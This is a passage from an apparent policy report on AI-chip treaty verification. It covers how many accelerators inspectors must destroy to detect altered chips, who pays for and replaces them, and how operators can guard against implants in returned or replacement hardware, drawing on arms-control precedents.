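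A computer could also compare the full layout with the images and show the examiners only the differences. Baker and colleagues warn that such confidentiality-preserving technology is secure only if the inspectorate has other reasons to trust the hardware and software it runs on, so the comparison should not run on the model of chip under suspicion. An older, simpler computer that both sides had examined would be slower but easier to trust.

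The designer would also have to prove that it had not changed the layout file to hide a difference. Harack and colleagues describe how a party can commit to many pieces of data and later reveal only a small fraction for checking. The designer could divide the layout into small squares and give both sides a hash of each before the examination. If the computer flagged one square, the designer could reveal only that square, and both sides could check it against its hash.

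If the examiners find no unexplained differences, a short statement of that result, the regions they compared and the resolution they used would usually be enough. The operator would have little reason to ask for more, but the inspectorate might be less satisfied if the designer had placed some regions off limits, as with the OPCW's restricted mode. The inspectorate should therefore be free to choose the regions after the designer has committed to the layout.

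An accusation requires more disclosure. At 28 nm, two logic cells occupy little more than one square micrometre, so the operator's expert could confirm a swap from a very small part of the image and layout. Showing what the swap does may require tracing wires across a much larger area, which the designer might refuse to reveal. If so, the inspectorate could report that the chip differed from its declared layout at a particular place, but not that the difference was a backdoor. The operator might blame a manufacturing error, and the finding would probably be too weak to justify a penalty, though it could justify examining another module.

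## How many chips are destroyed and who replaces them

An inspectorate investigating one suspicious module may need to destroy only that module and perhaps a reference chip. It has to destroy many more to draw a conclusion about the chips still running. Scher and Thiergart suggest examining "a small number" of randomly selected chips, but the number needed depends on how many altered chips the inspectorate can tolerate missing.

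### The sample size for a large stock

Suppose somebody has altered a fraction f of an operator's chips. A chip drawn at random is unaltered with probability 1 − f. If the stock is much larger than the sample, the chance that n random chips are all unaltered is (1 − f)ⁿ. An inspectorate that wants to find at least one altered chip with probability p must make this chance no larger than 1 − p. Solving for n gives:

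n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − f)

To have a 95% chance of picking at least one altered chip, inspectors need to sample 29 chips if 10% of the stock is altered, 299 if 1% is altered, and 2,995 if 0.1% is altered. Dividing 3 by the altered fraction gives nearly the same answers. The formula does not include the size of the stock, so a sample of 299 works about as well for a million chips as for 100,000.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker 2023), an earlier study by the RAND paper's lead researcher, uses the same formula but replaces f with M/N, the number of chips a serious violation would need divided by the total number of chips. This is a sensible way to choose f. If a forbidden training run would need 1,000 altered chips and the operator has 100,000 chips, inspectors should plan for f = 1%.

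### What the destroyed chips reveal about the rest

If all 299 chips are unaltered, the inspectorate can say with 95% confidence that less than 1% of the stock is altered. A stock of 100,000 could still contain almost 1,000 altered chips, so this result doesn't show that the stock is clean.

Even this limited conclusion requires a complete list of the operator's chips and a random draw from it. The conclusion applies only to the day of the draw, since the operator could alter chips later, and only to the stock as a whole. If the operator has ten sites of equal size, 299 chips provide about 30 per site, which is enough to detect alterations to 10% of a site's chips, but not 1%.

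Testers who find one altered chip learn little about how many others there are. One altered chip among 299 tested is consistent, at 95% confidence, with anything from fewer than ten to about 1,850 altered chips in a stock of 100,000. *TPAD* (Wu, Ganesan and colleagues, 2015), a Stanford paper on detecting hardware Trojans, assumes that testers would stop at the first Trojan and declare the rest of the batch untrustworthy. A data center operator would resist writing off 100,000 chips because of one altered chip. It might be better to design a non-destructive test for that particular alteration and run it on all the others.

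### Mistakes by the laboratory

The formula assumes that the laboratory never misses an alteration. If it recognises an altered chip only with probability d, the chance of finding one in each draw falls from f to df:

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − df)

Nobody has published a value of d for a current accelerator. For illustration, Puschner and colleagues found 92.5% of the changes across their four older chips, but only half of the replaced cells on the most advanced of the four. At these rates, an inspectorate looking for alterations to 1% of the stock would need 323 or 598 chips, respectively, instead of 299. Examining only part of a chip package also reduces d. If a package has two logic dies and the laboratory images only one, chosen at random, it will miss half of the alterations confined to a single die.

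False alarms also add up as more chips are examined. If a laboratory wrongly reports an alteration in 1% of untouched chips, it has a 95% chance of falsely accusing an honest operator when it examines 299 of that operator's chips. A large sample therefore needs a much lower false-alarm rate than a single examination, or a rule that a second team must confirm each finding while the layer is still intact.

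### Small stocks

When the sample is a large part of the stock, each unaltered chip removed noticeably raises the share of altered chips among the rest, so inspectors need somewhat fewer chips. For a 95% chance of picking at least one altered chip when 1% are altered, they need 299 chips from a very large stock but 258 from a stock of 1,000, which is still more than a quarter of it.

Wu and colleagues show that destructive testing quickly becomes impractical as the number of altered chips falls. They calculate that for a 99% chance of finding at least one of 50 altered chips among 100,000, testers must destroy 8% of the batch. With five altered chips among 10,000, the proportion altered is the same, but testers must destroy 58%. (A direct calculation gives closer to 9% and 60%.) With one altered chip among 10,000, they must destroy 99%.

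### The price of a sample

The Next Web (2026), citing Reuters, reported in April that a server with NVIDIA's B300 chips had a US list price of around $550,000. Such a server normally holds eight B300s, so the price per chip is about $68,750, including a share of the server's other parts.

| Share of chips altered | Chips destroyed, perfect laboratory | Cost | Chips destroyed, laboratory that misses half | Cost |
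|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | $2.0 million | 59 | $4.1 million |
| 1% | 299 | $20.6 million | 598 | $41.1 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $206 million | 5,990 | $412 million |

These figures are probably too high for a module alone. The research group Epoch AI estimates from 2025 sales that NVIDIA earned about $38,000 to $49,000 per chip in its closely related GB300 systems. But prices are rising, and Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026) reports that the increase will apply to systems shipped early next year.

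Laboratory time may limit how many chips can be examined more than the price of the chips does. A laboratory with one single-beam microscope would need more than seven years to image 100 layers on each of 299 chips, even if it imaged only the security block, at about 2.2 hours per layer.

An honest operator also loses more chips than a dishonest one, because the laboratory can stop once it finds an altered chip. If 10% of the stock is altered, a perfect laboratory examining chips one at a time will on average find an altered one at about the tenth attempt. If nothing is altered, it has to examine the whole sample. This is a good reason to compensate operators whose chips pass.

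### Why Shavit's numbers are not numbers of destroyed chips

Shavit's formula answers a related question: how many chips must inspectors check to catch at least one that took part in a forbidden training run? With some of the letters changed to avoid confusion with those above, it is:

n = [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H / aTC)(1 − e^(−rM)))] × M / T

- H is the number of operations above which a training run counts as large.
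- a is the number of operations one chip can perform in a day.
- T is the length of the run in days, and C is the number of chips the owner has.
- r is the average number of times a day that a chip saves a snapshot of the weights in its memory.
- M is the number of days between rounds of inspections.

H / aT is the smallest number of chips that could complete the run in T days, and dividing it by C gives their share of the stock. The expression with e is the chance that a chip in the run saved at least one snapshot between two rounds. Multiplying by M / T reduces the sample for each round, because inspectors get several chances to catch a long run. The formula covers only runs of at least 2H operations, since a snapshot from the first H operations could belong to a run that stopped within the limit.

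Shavit's table includes PaLM, a language model that Google announced in 2022. Training it took 2.56 × 10²⁴ operations, which 82 H100s could perform in a year. For a 90% chance of catching such a run within 30 days of its end, inspectors would have to check about 3% of the owner's chips each year, which is 29 chips out of 1,000, 2,980 out of 100,000, or 299,000 out of 10 million.

In one of Shavit's examples, catching a run of about 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world would take roughly 232,000 inspections a year, all of which would leave the chip intact. Shavit thinks one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, so 232 inspectors would be enough, slightly fewer than the IAEA had in 2021. Destroying 232,000 chips a year would cost about $16 billion at the B300 server price, so an inspectorate that adopted Shavit's scheme would have to destroy a much smaller sample to test whether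 the chips' logs could be trusted.

Several owners could also contribute chips to a shared run, each too few to detect. Shavit proposes treating all the owners as one and sampling from their combined stock. This requires many more inspections and is probably practical only for the largest runs.

### When one altered chip is enough

Harack and colleagues object that nobody can prove two chips identical, so a clean sample does not clear any particular chip that is still running. The calculations above are consistent with this, since they only put an upper limit on how many chips could be altered.

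The other objection is more serious, because one altered chip may be enough to spy on a whole group of connected chips. A 95% chance of finding a single altered chip requires destroying 95% of the stock, so no affordable sample would help.

Some kinds of cheating, however, require altering many chips. Baker argues that random sampling finds violations quickly when they involve many items and the number of compliant items is not vastly larger. An operator that wanted to hide a large training run from Shavit's logging system would have to falsify or disable the logs on most of the chips involved. If that meant tampering with 5,000 chips out of 100,000, destroying 59 chips chosen at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one that had been altered.

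Sampling is therefore well suited to checking a limit on large training runs. To protect a group of chips from a single spy chip, however, the owner would do better to encrypt the traffic between the chips or monitor the group's outside connections, and to destroy a chip only if there is a specific reason to suspect it.

### Screening many chips and destroying few

Inspectors can reduce the cost by testing many chips non-destructively and destroying only those that look suspicious. Suppose that 1% of the chips are altered, and that photographs, electrical tests and X-rays together flag 30% of altered chips and 1% of unaltered ones. These rates are invented to illustrate the method.

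Inspectors who screened 998 chips would have a 95% chance of flagging at least one altered chip. They would flag about 13 chips on average, three altered and ten untouched. Destroying 13 chips would cost about $900,000, compared with $20.6 million for the 299 needed without screening. Shavit estimates that the screening would take one inspector about a year, but removing heat sinks and taking X-rays would probably make it slower.

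But a competent cheat would choose an alteration that the screen cannot detect, such as a single cut wire, so inspectors should also destroy some chips that passed. If they destroyed 29 of these at random, they would have a 95% chance of discovering an invisible alteration that affected at least 10% of the chips that passed. The flagged chips could not count towards the 29, because inspectors did not choose them at random, so the total would rise to 42 chips and $2.9 million.

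Factory sampling would save more if the concern is a Trojan built into a whole production run. Destroying 299 chips from a run of a million would add about $21 to the cost of each chip, and every buyer could rely on the same examination.

### What existing law says about paying for samples

No binding rule requires an inspectorate to replace an AI chip it destroys. The nearest rules concern nuclear material, chemicals and consumer products.

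Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, the Agency and a member state each pay their own expenses. The Agency repays extraordinary expenses caused by a specific request only if it agreed to do so in advance. It must also pay for any additional measuring or sampling that its inspectors request. A chip agreement should state explicitly that the cost of sampling includes the price of a destroyed chip. An operator could argue that the INFCIRC/153 rule already implies this, but its drafters were thinking of small amounts of nuclear material.

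Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, member states share the OPCW's costs, and the OPCW reimburses the inspected state for expenses such as the inspectors' transport and lodging. States that possess chemical weapons must normally pay for verifying their storage and destruction. If a state abuses its right to request a challenge inspection, the OPCW's Executive Council must consider whether that state should bear some of the cost. The Convention sets no price for samples, presumably because a few hundred grams of soil or solvent are worth very little.

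The 1998 US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets owners sue the US government in the Court of Federal Claims if OPCW inspectors take their property without just compensation. Owners therefore do not have to sue the OPCW, which would normally have immunity as an international organisation. Countries that joined a chip agreement could pass similar laws.

Domestic product regulators often make payment depend on the result. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) pays for samples of imported goods only if they comply with the law. US food and drug law requires inspectors to leave a receipt for samples they take from a factory. For food, drugs and cosmetics, they normally collect at least twice the amount needed for analysis so that the owner can have a portion tested. They may collect less if the larger amount would cost more than $150, a limit that would exempt every AI chip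 if a similar rule applied to chips.

EU Regulation 2019/1020 on market surveillance lets authorities acquire product samples, even under a cover identity, and reverse-engineer them. EU countries may let their authorities recover all their costs, including the cost of testing, from a company whose product breaks the rules. Buying chips under a cover identity would be a good way to get reference chips that the manufacturer had not specially prepared, but it would not reveal what an operator had done to the chips in its own racks.

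National laws differ on whether owners are compensated for samples when a product passes. Germany's food law normally gives owners nothing for official samples, but requires compensation of up to the selling price where refusing it would cause undue hardship. Losing 299 accelerators without compensation would be a much greater hardship than losing a typical food sample.

### What a replacement clause would have to settle

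The rest of this section is a proposal, since no agreement yet covers these points for chips.

Paying only for compliant samples, as the FDA does, would give a chip inspectorate a financial reason to find violations. It would be safer for a common fund to pay for every module when the two sides seal the box, whatever the laboratory later finds. If the laboratory confirms a violation and the operator loses any appeal, the fund could reclaim the payment and the cost of the examination. A state that requested an examination in bad faith should pay for it, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Governments could finance the fund with a small fee on each new chip.

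The agreement also has to specify which price to use when compensating owners. According to The Next Web, B300 servers were selling in China in April for about 7 million yuan, or $1 million, nearly twice the US list price, partly because of tighter enforcement against smuggling. Paying the local market price would reward owners of smuggled chips, but the US list price might not be enough to buy a legal replacement. A reasonable compromise would be the price the manufacturer would charge that operator in a lawful sale on the day of removal.

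Cash may not get the operator a new module soon, so the inspectorate should have to replace the module and pay cash only as a fallback. Large operators already keep spares because some modules fail in normal use. The technician could install a spare during the inspectors' visit, and the inspectorate would then have perhaps 30 days to replenish the operator's stock, provided the replacement had its export permit. Using a spare would also give the operator time to check the replacement for implants before using it. If the inspectorate missed the deadline, it would pay for the lost computing time.

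By default, the replacement for a destroyed chip should be the same model, with the same amount of memory and compatible firmware. An operator cannot plug a GB300 into a server built for H100s. During training, chips also wait for each other at every step, so a faster replacement would spend much of its time idle and a slower one would hold up the rest. The two sides might still disagree about what counts as an equivalent chip. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 cost about $26,000 in 2025 and that a GB300 provided 2.33 times as much performance per dollar. An inspectorate could argue from this that about $11,000 worth of newer hardware would replace an H100's computing power, although the operator cannot buy part of a GB300.

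The replacement should also cover everything the operator loses. In an eight-chip H100 server, this is normally one module. NVIDIA's GB200 systems combine two AI chips and an ordinary processor in one unit. Epoch AI reports that HSBC analysts priced this unit at $60,000 to $70,000. If removing one chip would put the whole unit out of service, inspectors would owe the operator a whole unit. They should also compensate the operator if opening the server voids the manufacturer's warranty.

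Eventually the manufacturer will stop making the model. Epoch AI estimates that spending on H100s and H200s fell from about $23 billion in the third quarter of 2024 to $0.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025. The inspectorate could order spares before production ends. If it expected to destroy 299 chips a year from a stock of 100,000, five years' supply would be 1,495, or about 1.5% of the stock. If the spares ran out, it could offer the operator a used module from another site, which both sides would check first. As a last resort, it could replace the whole server, but destroying one old chip would then cost as much as buying eight new ones.

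The agreement has to settle who owns the remains of the chips. If ownership passes to the inspectorate when the box is sealed, the operator should keep its rights over any data in the flash memory, and the designer should keep its rights over the circuit. The inspectorate should not sell the fragments or study them for other purposes. It should keep them under two locks until the deadline for disputes has passed, then have them ground up in front of both sides, unless an export permit requires their return to the supplier.

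## The fear that returned hardware carries implants

A destroyed chip poses no threat to its former operator, but other hardware may come back from the laboratory, and the operator also needs a replacement for whatever the laboratory destroyed. The circuit board can survive if the examiners only needed the die, and in some newer systems the tray also holds other, intact AI chips. Inspectors might take several candidate modules, screen them and destroy only the suspicious ones. A sealed reserve sample may never be opened.

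Returned hardware could carry an implant, which is a component, circuit change or altered firmware added while the hardware was out of its owner's hands. Baker expects users of AI chips to oppose verification partly because they fear spies and saboteurs, but points out that in nuclear arms control, states accepted foreign inspectors and equipment near sensitive sites. However, those inspectors did not give the host parts to install in its own missiles.

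The operator's argument for refusing returned hardware depends on four premises: outsiders had time alone with it, an implant can be small enough to miss, checks on arrival would not find it, and the gain would justify the effort of planting it.

### Time alone with the hardware

The best evidence for the first premise is a 2010 internal report by the US National Security Agency (NSA), which Edward Snowden leaked and the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in May 2014. It describes how the agency intercepted servers and routers on their way to foreign targets, took them to a secret location, installed implants, repackaged them and sent them on. An accompanying photograph shows people opening a Cisco box. Cisco denied helping, and its chief executive complained to President Obama.

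The account comes from the agency that did the work, so it is much stronger evidence than an outsider's allegation. But the NSA intercepted ordinary commercial shipments, which had no escort and no seals from the customer. Dual custody is meant to prevent outsiders from being alone with a module. It could still fail, since the Los Alamos testers needed only four minutes on average to defeat a seal.

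The strength of the premise therefore depends on the custody log. Outsiders had little opportunity to alter a board if the operator's escort stayed with it throughout. But if the board was left unguarded overnight, the operator could reasonably refuse to reinstall it, even if every seal looked intact. A replacement chip is harder to assess because the operator has no record of it before delivery.

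### Small enough to miss

In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese operatives had hidden tiny spy chips on server boards made for Super Micro, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Super Micro all denied it. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt Apple's and Amazon's denials. In December, Super Micro announced that an outside firm it had hired to test its boards had found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer version in 2021, which Super Micro also rejected.

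Nobody has publicly produced one of the altered boards, so the story is poor evidence that anyone has carried out such an attack. Security researchers soon showed, however, that the idea was technically plausible. Trammell Hudson demonstrated a proof of concept on a Super Micro board in December 2018. The following year, Monta Elkins added a chip about 5 millimetres across to a commercial firewall, which gave him control of the device. Both had unrestricted access to their own equipment, and neither had to hide the change from a suspicious owner who had photographs of the original board.

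An implant does not need to be a visible component. Altered firmware takes up no space, and a change within the die could be far smaller than anything Elkins added. A laboratory that can delayer an accelerator might well have the equipment to make such a change.

### Whether checks on arrival would find it

Ordinary performance tests are not enough, because hardware with an implant may work correctly until it is in use. Tolk's *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (2007) calls this a "hidden switch" and recommends also comparing the hardware with a trusted copy by eye, by X-ray and under a microscope.

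The operator can do better than that with a returned module by comparing it with its own earlier state. If the operator photographed and X-rayed the board before it left, a second set of images should reveal an added component or fresh solder, and variation between units would not affect the comparison. The operator could also compare the flash memory's contents with an earlier copy, allowing for any changes the examiners recorded.

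These checks would probably catch the kinds of implant in the Bloomberg story and the demonstrations. They would be much less likely to catch a change within the die, because no practical method can image all of a modern accelerator's circuits without destroying the chip. The operator's third premise is therefore too broad for a returned circuit board but reasonable for a returned chip. The premise is also stronger for a replacement, because there are no earlier images to compare it with.

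### Whether the gain would justify the effort

Governments have some reason to hide devices in AI servers. In August 2025, Fortune (2025) summarised a Reuters report that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips. According to The Nation Thailand's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025), two people with direct knowledge told Reuters about the trackers and said they were used only in shipments under investigation. Crouse (2025), in *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips*, adds that the shipments included Dell and Super Micro servers with NVIDIA and AMD chips.

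Five other people in the server supply chain told Reuters that they knew of the trackers, according to I-Connect007. The devices, some about the size of a smartphone, were usually in the packaging, but in one case in 2024 they were inside the servers. Dell said it was unaware of any such government programme, NVIDIA said it did not install secret trackers in its products, and Super Micro declined to discuss its security practices. The Decoder's *U.S. authorities have reportedly embedded secret GPS trackers in shipments* notes that the US government has not officially confirmed the practice.

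If the reports are accurate, a government was willing to hide hardware in AI servers, but for the limited purpose of tracking where the servers went. An inspectorate already knows where a declared data center is, so it would gain little from hiding a tracker in a replacement module.

Stealing a model would be worth far more, and one altered chip might be enough. But a spy would have to get the data out past the operator's monitoring. Sabotage needs no outgoing connection, so an implant that quietly corrupted calculations or disabled a module might be easier to use.

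The operator should also compare this risk with the one it already takes. It may buy thousands of chips a year from a foreign manufacturer and receive them by ordinary freight. An intelligence service would probably find it easier to intercept one of those deliveries than a module with two escorts. But a replacement module is going to a known data center, perhaps even a known rack, which makes it an attractive target for a spy interested in that site.

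### China's questions about the H20

The H20 dispute shows that a government can take this kind of fear seriously without publishing any physical evidence. NVIDIA designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. Fortune (2025) reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company on 31 July 2025 over the risk that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely. According to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), the regulator asked for an explanation and supporting documents.

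The regulator based its concern on statements by Americans. It cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, it also cited unnamed American AI experts as saying that NVIDIA's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were already mature. It did not publish any findings from a chip, such as an altered circuit or a suspicious signal.

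NVIDIA denied the allegation in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which states that its chips contain none of these and argues that they never should, because hackers could exploit them too. It cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. It also distinguishes a hardware kill switch from optional software that the customer controls, such as a phone's remote wipe.

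Neither a manufacturer's denial nor a laboratory's failure to find a backdoor can prove that a chip has none. Beijing acted without a technical answer. By 12 August, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) was reporting, from unnamed sources, that authorities had discouraged companies from using the H20, particularly for government and national security work. China also wants its companies to buy domestic chips, so we cannot tell from the warning how seriously officials took the security risk. An inspectorate should still expect some operators to refuse foreign replacements on security grounds, whether or not they believe the risk is real.

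### Never returning anything

The simplest remedy is a rule that no hardware returns to service once it has left the operator's custody. Tolk describes a similar practice in arms control. Inspectors may take randomly selected devices to a trusted laboratory for tests that are often destructive, and the sample "is never returned for use in an operational system".

The rule costs almost nothing when the laboratory has destroyed a module's chip, because a used circuit board is worth little without its chip. It costs much more for candidates that pass their tests. If inspectors took away all 998 chips in the earlier screening example, the operator would need replacements worth about $69 million at the B300 server price, even though the laboratory might destroy only a few dozen. Inspectors should therefore screen chips inside the data center, with the operator's technician handling them, and remove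 only those they intend to destroy or keep in reserve.

If a whole tray leaves the building, the no-return rule also has to cover all of it. Otherwise, the operator might get back several intact chips along with the board. If a technician can separate the suspect module on site, the rest of the tray can stay there.

The rule leaves two gaps. The inspectorate would hold intact modules, with any keys or logs in them, until they are destroyed. The rule also does not cover replacements, which the operator knows least about.

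### Buying from the operator's own supplier

The operator could buy the replacement itself and bill the inspectorate, so that the inspectorate never handles the new module. This is probably the best default, because the module would be no less trustworthy than the others the operator buys.

Anonymous purchases would reduce the risk further. Tolk recommends "blind buys", in which the seller does not know what the equipment is for, so an adversary cannot single it out for alteration. Tolk also suggests buying enough security-critical parts for the entire inspection regime, from a single production lot where practical, so they are easier to compare. A large operator could include a few replacements in its normal order and draw from its general stock of spares, so neither the supplier nor the inspectorate would know which unit was going into the inspected rack.

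A Chinese operator that needs an American export licence would find it harder to buy secretly, because the US government would know who was buying. Under the testing rule of January 2026, some chips also pass through an American laboratory before export. Anonymous buying would not protect against a backdoor in the whole production run. Buying from the operator's own supplier therefore helps with distrust of the inspectorate, but not with distrust of the manufacturer or its government.

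### Quarantine and firmware checks

An operator that accepts returned or supplied modules can first run them in a rack with no outside connection. There it can replace the contents of the flash memory with its own trusted copy, check the chip's attestation and watch for attempts to communicate. These steps would deal with most altered firmware, but not with malicious code in the chip's permanent memory or changes to its circuits.

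In *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024) propose a more demanding test for radiation detectors that nuclear arms control inspectors have to leave with the host. Before handing over a detector, the inspectors run it through a secret series of random settings and record its output. When they get it back, they repeat the series and compare the results.

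Radioactive decay is random, so two honest runs never match exactly. For each pair of runs, the test therefore calculates:

χ²/ν = (1/J) × Σ (pⱼ − p′ⱼ)² / (pⱼ + p′ⱼ)

Here pⱼ and p′ⱼ are the counts in energy channel j before and after, and J is the number of channels (1,024 in the experiment). A result near 1 means the difference is about what chance would produce, and a much larger result suggests tampering.

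In demonstrations with a sodium iodide detector, the test caught two kinds of tampering. One attack falsifies readings only during a planned inspection, so an ordinary test on another day would miss it. The random settings include the system's clock, so the test may trigger the malicious code. Vavrek and colleagues caution that running more comparisons also produces more false alarms, so the alarm threshold has to be set carefully.

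An operator could adapt this to a module by running random workloads at different clock speeds and power limits before removal, then repeating them on return. Timing and power consumption would replace the radiation counts. This is untested, and ordinary wear or a new heat sink might change the results. The method would not work as well for a replacement module, because the operator would have to compare its results with those of a different unit.

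An implant could also stay dormant until the quarantine ends. The leaked NSA report mentions one that first made contact several months after the agency planted it, though the customer may have taken that long to connect the equipment. A 30-day quarantine would have missed it either way. After the quarantine, the operator could limit the module to less sensitive work, much as Beijing reportedly applied its H20 advice most strictly to government uses.

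### One unit to use and one to destroy

The operator could learn more if it had the right to destroy some of the units it receives. Arms control researchers have developed this idea for radiation detectors that measure nuclear warheads. The host fears the detector will record secrets, and the inspectors fear the host has rigged it. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) observes that each side will typically want to be the last to have access to the detector.

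Their solution is to build several identical copies of the detector. The host checks them all, then the inspectors randomly choose one for the measurement and at least one to take apart at home. Any others stay under joint seal as spares. This lets the inspectors examine a copy as closely as they like, without the host having to let them open the detector that measured the warhead.

For chips, the inspectorate would be the supplier and the operator would make the choice. The inspectorate would deliver two replacement modules of the same model, and the operator would flip a coin to decide which one to install and which to have taken apart. The inspectorate could not know beforehand which module would be installed. If it altered both, the one taken apart would contain an implant, and if it altered only one, there would be a 50% chance that the operator had that one taken apart.

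MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues warn in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool* against treating random selection as a panacea, because it works only if nobody changes either copy after the choice. That is hard to ensure for inspectors whose detector stays in a foreign weapons facility. It would be easier for a chip operator, which could put one module straight into its own rack and guard the other.

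The same paper recommends choosing between small modules instead of whole measurement systems, because modules are cheaper to duplicate and easier to transport. Accelerator modules suit this approach well. Duplicating a complete server would mean buying eight extra chips to protect against an implant in one replacement.

The operator should not examine the second module alone, because an operator looking for an excuse to leave the agreement could insert an implant and claim to have found it. Both sides should seal the module immediately after the coin toss and open it together, under the same rules as any other destructive examination.

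### Treaties and an exercise

START, the 1991 US–Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, used part of this method. Under the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission's *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment*, the inspecting side first gave the host one of almost every item in its detector set, to buy or examine. The host had 30 days to decide whether to permit the equipment. It could then partly dismantle the sets brought for actual inspections, but only with the inspectors present and without damaging the equipment.

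The inspecting side could store up to three sets at each point of entry, in its own tamper-proof containers. When an inspection team arrived, it checked the containers, chose a set and had up to four hours to confirm that the set worked. A chip agreement would need something close to these rules, which gave the host a unit to keep and let inspectors choose among several. But the rules did not require a random draw, and the host's sample came before the sets that inspectors later used, so a clean sample did not guarantee that those sets were clean.

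Britain and Norway did use random selection in a December 2010 exercise. *The United Kingdom – Norway Initiative* (2012), a presentation by the two countries' experts, describes how British staff played the hosts of a nuclear weapons facility and Norwegians played foreign inspectors. The hosts insisted on supplying and attaching the seals. In return, they let the inspectors pick at random which seals to use and check that they were secure.

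According to the presentation, random selection "went some way to compensate" for the hosts' control of the equipment. It was awkward to have the hosts attach the seals and the inspectors check them afterwards, and the inspectors finished with little confidence in their results overall. The hosts were deliberately more confrontational than in earlier exercises and restricted information about the container, so the inspectors could not judge how well the seals protected it. A chip operator would face a similar problem if it could choose freely between two modules but had no design information to use when examining one.

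### How the odds grow

Suppose the supplier alters one module in each pair and the examination always finds an implant. The chance of catching the supplier in one choice is one half. It escapes k independent choices only if the coin favours it every time, so the chance of catching it at least once is:

P = 1 − (1/2)ᵏ

If the examination recognises an implant only with probability d, the chance falls to 1 − (1 − d/2)ᵏ.

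| Pairs, each with one altered module | Chance of catching the supplier, perfect examination | Chance if the examination misses half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 75% | 44% |
| 3 | 88% | 58% |
| 5 | 97% | 76% |
| 7 | 99% | 87% |

A supplier that needs implants in many modules will therefore probably be caught early. Five pairs are enough for a 95% chance of catching it if the examination is perfect, and 11 pairs are enough if the examination misses half of all implants.

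These odds improve only if the supplier keeps cheating. If it alters only one module, the chance of catching it stays at 50% however many pairs there are. One implant may be all a spy needs, so the operator might want better odds for its most sensitive servers. It could ask for a larger group, install one module and destroy the rest. With one altered module among n, the chance of destroying it is (n − 1)/n. Reaching 95% takes a group of 20, and the 19 destroyed modules would cost about $1.3 million at the B300 server price.

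Few inspectorates would pay that for every replacement. But a 50% chance of exposure may be enough to deter an inspectorate, which could lose its authority over a single proven implant. The same chance would do less to deter an intelligence service that tampered with the modules without the inspectorate's knowledge, since the inspectorate would take most of the blame.

Pairs are therefore most useful when the operator cannot buy its own replacement, for example because the manufacturer has stopped making the model and the inspectorate holds the remaining spares. But spares would already be scarce then, and pairs double the number of modules needed.

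### When the operator supplies the equipment

The inspectorate likewise fears that the host will tamper with equipment the inspection relies on, such as the server that carries its challenge at the rack. If the laboratory is in the operator's country, the host could also tamper with the microscope's software so that it hides an alteration. Even a camera or a power supply could give the host a way to interfere.

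Arms control inspectors have sometimes accepted this risk. According to the US State Department's *Annex 8 to the Inspection Protocol*, START inspectors used satellite receivers that the inspected side provided. A receiver might have given a false position, but inspectors could compare it with a map. An inspector examining a chip through someone else's electron microscope would have fewer ways to notice an error.

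Bringing their own equipment does not fully protect inspectors either, because the host will want to examine it. Under New START, the US–Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, the inspecting side had to send its detectors or copies of them 30 days ahead. The host could partly dismantle the equipment during an eight-hour examination with the inspectors present, and the equipment stayed in a host-controlled building between inspections. Vavrek and colleagues, who describe these rules, call such examinations a prime opportunity for tampering, particularly if the inspectors are absent.

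The treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities* reduced the risk during storage. It allowed equipment to be stored in containers with the inspecting side's locks and seals, and required both sides to be present whenever anyone accessed it. A chip inspectorate could store its cameras and test servers in the same way.

Baker and colleagues want both sides to vet the devices that would monitor AI data centers, partly because such devices could leak secrets. Random choice would work well for small devices like these. The inspectorate could bring four identical test servers and let the operator take one apart. The inspectorate could then choose one of the others for the inspection and take another home to check that the operator had not altered it. The fourth would remain under joint seal as a spare.

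Nobody will buy four electron microscopes for this purpose. If the microscope is in the operator's country, the inspectorate would have to rely on guards, its own software and unannounced test samples. For example, it could ask the laboratory to image a control chip with planted alterations immediately before the suspect chip, and stop the examination if the images didn't show the alterations.
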